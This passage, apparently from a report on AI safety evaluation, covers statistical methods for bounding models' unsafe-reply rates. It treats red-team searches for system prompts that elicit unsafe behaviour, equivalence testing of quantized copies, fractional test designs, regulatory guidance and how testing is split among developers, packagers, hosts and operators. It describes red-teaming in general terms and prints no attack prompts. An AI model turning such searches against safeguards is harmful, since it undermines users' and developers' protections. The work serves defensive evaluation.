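To bound the failure rate of the worst configuration on a list, a tester can calculate a 95% upper confidence bound for each configuration and report the highest. This requires no correction for the number of configurations, because the reported bound can be too low only if the worst configuration's true failure rate exceeds its own bound, which happens at most 5% of the time. The highest observed rate is less reliable because chance can inflate it. If 60 configurations all fail 2% of the time and each is tested on its own 500 prompts, the highest observed rate will be about 3.5% by chance alone. A tester should rerun the apparent worst configuration on new prompts before attributing its high failure rate to its settings.

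Testers can't list every possible system prompt, so they have to search for ones that cause unsafe behavior. A failed search is good evidence that a model is acceptable only if the same search usually succeeds against unsafe models and fails against acceptable ones. Kaur recommends measuring the search's success rate on a reference model that already has the problem. Developers almost never report this rate. Suppose a search succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed search then improves the odds that a model is acceptable by a factor of nine. If the search succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the factor is only 1.5. An expert who tries 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one search, not 100 independent trials.

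### When nothing fails

Suppose a model gives no unsafe replies to n independent prompts. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. Because ln 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a model had no failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts, the upper bound would be 0.57%, or one in 174.

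Such a result can be strong or weak evidence, depending on the rates being compared. By Kaur's formula, it favours a true rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by almost 14 to 1, but a rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1. A developer worried about failures that happen once in 10,000 requests should therefore publish the bound of one in 174 as well as reporting that it saw no harmful replies.

The rule also assumes independent prompts, but benchmark builders often write many prompts from one template. If prompts come in families of ten and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 1.1%.

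Replies to the same prompt are not independent. The model card for Claude 2, which Kaur uses as an example, reported harmful replies to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. If one harmful reply was enough to count a prompt, the share of harmful replies could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. In nine public disclosures that Kaur reviewed, only one result came with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

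### Showing that a changed copy is equivalent

A packager that makes a 4-bit copy may want to claim that the original's test result still applies. Showing this takes five steps.

1. Before running anything, the packager fixes a margin, m, the largest change in the failure rate that it would accept.
2. It sends the same n prompts to the original and the copy, and has the same judge label all the replies.
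3. It counts the prompts on which only the copy is unsafe (b) and those on which only the original is (c). The change in the failure rate is (b − c)/n.
4. It calculates a 90% interval for the change, which is (b − c)/n ± 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n.
5. It claims equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −m and +m.

A 90% interval is appropriate because the procedure amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for a rise and one for a fall. The table shows three invented results with a margin of 2 percentage points.

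| Prompts | Only the copy unsafe | Only the original unsafe | Change (pp) | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 22 | 14 | +1.6 | −0.4 to +3.6 | No | No |
| 3,000 | 114 | 102 | +0.4 | −0.4 to +1.2 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 405 | 315 | +0.9 | +0.5 to +1.3 | Yes | Yes |

A packager that ran only the first test could truthfully report no significant difference, even though the failure rate may have risen by 3.6 points. Small tests miss most differences, so accepting "no significant difference" as proof of equivalence would reward packagers for testing less. The last row shows a real change, but it is smaller than the maximum the packager had said it would accept.

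Singh gives a formula for planning the number of prompts, n = D × (2.49/m)², where D is the share of prompts on which the two versions disagree and m is the margin. Halving the margin therefore quadruples the number of prompts. The constant 2.49 gives an 80% chance of passing a one-sided test, which checks only that failures have risen by less than the margin. If the two versions have the same failure rate, the chance of passing a test that also checks that failures have fallen by less than the margin is only 60%. Raising that chance to 80% takes a constant of 2.93 and 39% more prompts. The 1,900 to 2,500 prompts calculated earlier for Q4_K_M copies are therefore enough to rule out a rise of 2 points, but ruling out a fall of 2 points as well takes about 2,600 to 3,400. Both tests need more prompts if the versions' failure rates truly differ.

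The margin must be narrower when the original failure rate is lower. With a margin of half a percentage point and results that disagree on 3% of prompts, the one-sided test needs about 7,400 prompts.

The tester should also run the whole comparison on a change that ought to have no effect, such as restarting the server or using a new random seed. If two runs of the original model differ by 3 points, a 3-point gap between the original and the 4-bit copy is poor evidence that rounding had any effect.

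*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* found that rewording the judge's instructions, which also should have no effect, changed DeepSeek V3's measured failure rate by up to 20.1 points and GPT-4.1's by at most 2.1. Across all 12 versions of the instructions, the rate for copyright requests varied by up to 39.6 points, while the rate for harassment stayed the same. Using the same judge for both copies removes much of this error from the difference between their rates, but not from each copy's own rate.

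### A plan with 60 cells

Suppose a developer wants to test four temperatures (0, 0.7, 1 and 1.3), three system prompts (its own, a typical operator's and none) and five versions of the weights (16-bit, Q8_0, Q5_K_M, Q4_K_M and AWQ). This gives 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 combinations of settings. With 500 prompts and three replies to each, every combination needs 1,500 replies, and the whole plan needs 90,000.

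If a cell has no failures, the cautious upper bound is 3/500, or 0.6%. Dividing by 1,500 instead gives 0.2%, but that bound is valid only if the three replies to each prompt are independent. At temperature 0 they will be nearly identical, so drawing one reply per prompt instead of three would save 15,000 replies and lose little information.

At 400 tokens per reply, 90,000 replies come to 36 million tokens. A server that produces 2,000 tokens a second would finish in five hours, so a developer can easily run the full plan. Adding more settings makes this harder. Testing every combination of two chat templates, four scaffolds and three cache formats would increase the number of cells from 60 to 1,440 and the number of replies from 90,000 to 2.16 million.

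A fractional design runs only some of the cells. The design below tests each pairing of a system prompt and a version of the weights at two temperatures instead of four, which halves the plan to 30 cells and 45,000 replies. The entries are the temperatures.

| System prompt | 16-bit | Q8_0 | Q5_K_M | Q4_K_M | AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's | 0, 1 | 0.7, 1.3 | 0, 1.3 | 0.7, 1 | 0, 1 |
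| None | 0.7, 1.3 | 0, 1.3 | 0.7, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.7, 1.3 |
| Operator's | 0, 1.3 | 0.7, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.7, 1.3 | 0, 1.3 |

To fill in the other 30 cells, the developer assumes that a given change in temperature shifts the log odds of failure by the same amount for every system prompt and every version of the weights. The results then depend on 18 numbers, one for each of the 15 pairings and three for the shifts from temperature 0. The 30 measured cells are enough to estimate these numbers, and the 12 extra measurements can be used to partly check the assumption.

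This design can estimate interactions between system prompts and versions of the weights, but not any interaction that involves temperature. If the AWQ copy fails badly under the developer's system prompt only at temperature 1.3, the developer would miss those failures and probably predict a low failure rate, because the design tests that pairing only at temperatures 0 and 1.

Interactions with temperature are reasonable to leave unmeasured, because Prasad and Pal found that compression and higher temperature together usually did no more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Nobody has comparable evidence for system prompts and compression. If the assumption about temperature holds, the 30 cells can support a claim about a weighted mix, but not about the worst of the 60, because the developer has never run the other 30.

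A developer could analyse results like these with a generalised linear mixed model, which estimates the effects of settings while accounting for differences in prompt difficulty. NIST applied such models to results from 22 language models on three capability benchmarks and found that this method often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

### What official documents ask for

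NIST released the main US guidance, AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, as a draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. NIST's list of AI news still showed no final version in early December. The voluntary practices cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on NIST's draft. The network's members are the EU and nine countries, including the United States. Following NIST's draft, the document gives three principles for designing a test: comparability, external validity and cost control. Under external validity, it says test conditions should match those of actual use as far as is practical. For a product that serves customers,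 for example, the prompt format, interaction style and task difficulty should resemble real use.

Comparability and external validity can conflict. Running every model at temperature 0 with the same system prompt makes scores easy to compare, but perhaps few people use any of the models that way. The International Network wants identical scoring in every case but lets prompts and sampling settings depend on the purpose of the test.

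The network's document leaves out refusal tests, tests of agents, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Most of the safety tests that developers run to support a release fall into one of these groups. Developers can still apply the network's advice on external validity to these tests, but the network does not ask them to.

According to the International Network, the third appendix of the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The chapter applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", not to makers of AI systems as such. Signing the code is optional. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers can show in other ways that they comply with the underlying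 law, and the law's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025 and enforcement is due to begin a year later.

A duty to demonstrate external validity is only useful for the target deployment it specifies. A developer could meet the duty for its own chat app and have no evidence about 4-bit copies of the model. How well tests before release predict what happens afterward is also an open question, according to NIST, which warns that some results are "unjustifiably generalized beyond the test setting".

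### Declaring assumptions and settings

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulators should make developers publish the assumptions behind their tests and justify them to outside experts. For tests of dangerous capabilities in existing models, they list three assumptions: the testers have thought of every route to harm, a model that fails the test task would also fail the real one, and the testers have drawn out everything the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, but see no clear way to justify them for a model that causes harm on its own.

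They would also halt development when a justification is inadequate. This rule is drastic, since they acknowledge that developers cannot yet justify many of the assumptions. A regulator could require the declarations without requiring the halt. Developers may respond with vague boilerplate, so the assumptions need to be specific enough for someone to check. A selection diagram provides such assumptions for a refusal test, because each arrow the developer leaves out is an assumption. One might be "people who delete our system prompt send the same kinds of requests as everyone else", which a host with logs could test.

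Kaur's template for reporting a test with no failures has 22 fields, including the number of replies per prompt and the correlation between results for related prompts. It has no separate field for temperature, system prompt or precision, so a developer could fill in every field and still leave readers unsure what it had tested. Singh's shorter standard for compressed models includes the margin, the paired test, the disagreement rate, the number of prompts run and required, and the result for each prompt. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adds a useful item, the further evidence needed to extend the result to other settings.

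The central claim can still fit in one sentence. For the example in the Background, it might be: "We sent each of 520 AdvBench requests once to the 16-bit weights, at temperature 0, with our own system prompt and chat template and no scaffold or filters, and our judge labelled 13 replies unsafe (2.5%, 95% interval 1.3% to 4.2%)." Links to the exact weights, the system prompt and the judge's instructions would let others repeat the test.

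### Who should test what

| Party | Settings it controls | Test it could run |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Original weights, recommended settings, its own products | The full or fractional grid, including popular formats and default settings |
| Packager | Rounding method, calibration data, the download's defaults | A paired comparison of the copy and the original |
| Host | Serving software, cache precision, chat template | The same comparison through its live service |
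| Operator | System prompt, scaffold, filters | A test of the finished product on prompts like its users' |

There is a good case for requiring developers to test some of the settings that packagers, hosts and operators choose, even though developers do not control those choices. If a developer tests a Q4_K_M copy, everyone who downloads that copy can use the result. Otherwise, thousands of operators would each have to run the test or, more likely, would skip it. Developers already have harmful prompts, a judge and staff who can check the judge's labels, while many packagers check only whether a copy is still capable. Developers can also foresee popular settings easily, because scans show which formats are common and the makers of local programs publish the programs' default temperatures.

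On the other hand, a developer cannot test every possible setting, because anyone can invent a new format the day after a release. Nor can it test an operator's private system prompt. If developers were responsible for every copy of a model, careless packagers would not have to answer for their own mistakes. Some developers might also stop publishing weights, which would hurt people who need to keep their data on their own machines, as well as the researchers who ran most of the experiments on quantized copies.

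These objections rule out requiring tests of every setting, but not requiring tests of the common ones. One workable way to divide the testing would be for the developer to test the default settings of the main programs and the most popular formats at the time of release. Anyone who changed a setting to one the developer hadn't tested would then run a paired comparison.

A hobbyist could run this test if the developer published the prompts, the judge's instructions and the original's label for each prompt. The hobbyist would then need to run only the compressed copy, and generating 2,500 replies of 300 tokens each would take about seven hours at 30 tokens a second. But other developers could train their models on public prompts, which would make the test less informative. Kaur recommends that independent bodies hold prompts under controlled access, and such a body could also test copies that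 packagers submit.

Dividing the tests between parties can still leave combinations untested. A packager may test its 4-bit copy of a model with the developer's system prompt, while an operator tests its own system prompt on the 16-bit original, and both may find little change. If the operator then uses its prompt with the 4-bit copy, its customers will use a configuration that nobody has tested. Only the operator has both the prompt and the 4-bit copy. If it ran 300 suitable prompts on that configuration without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for such prompts would be about 1%.
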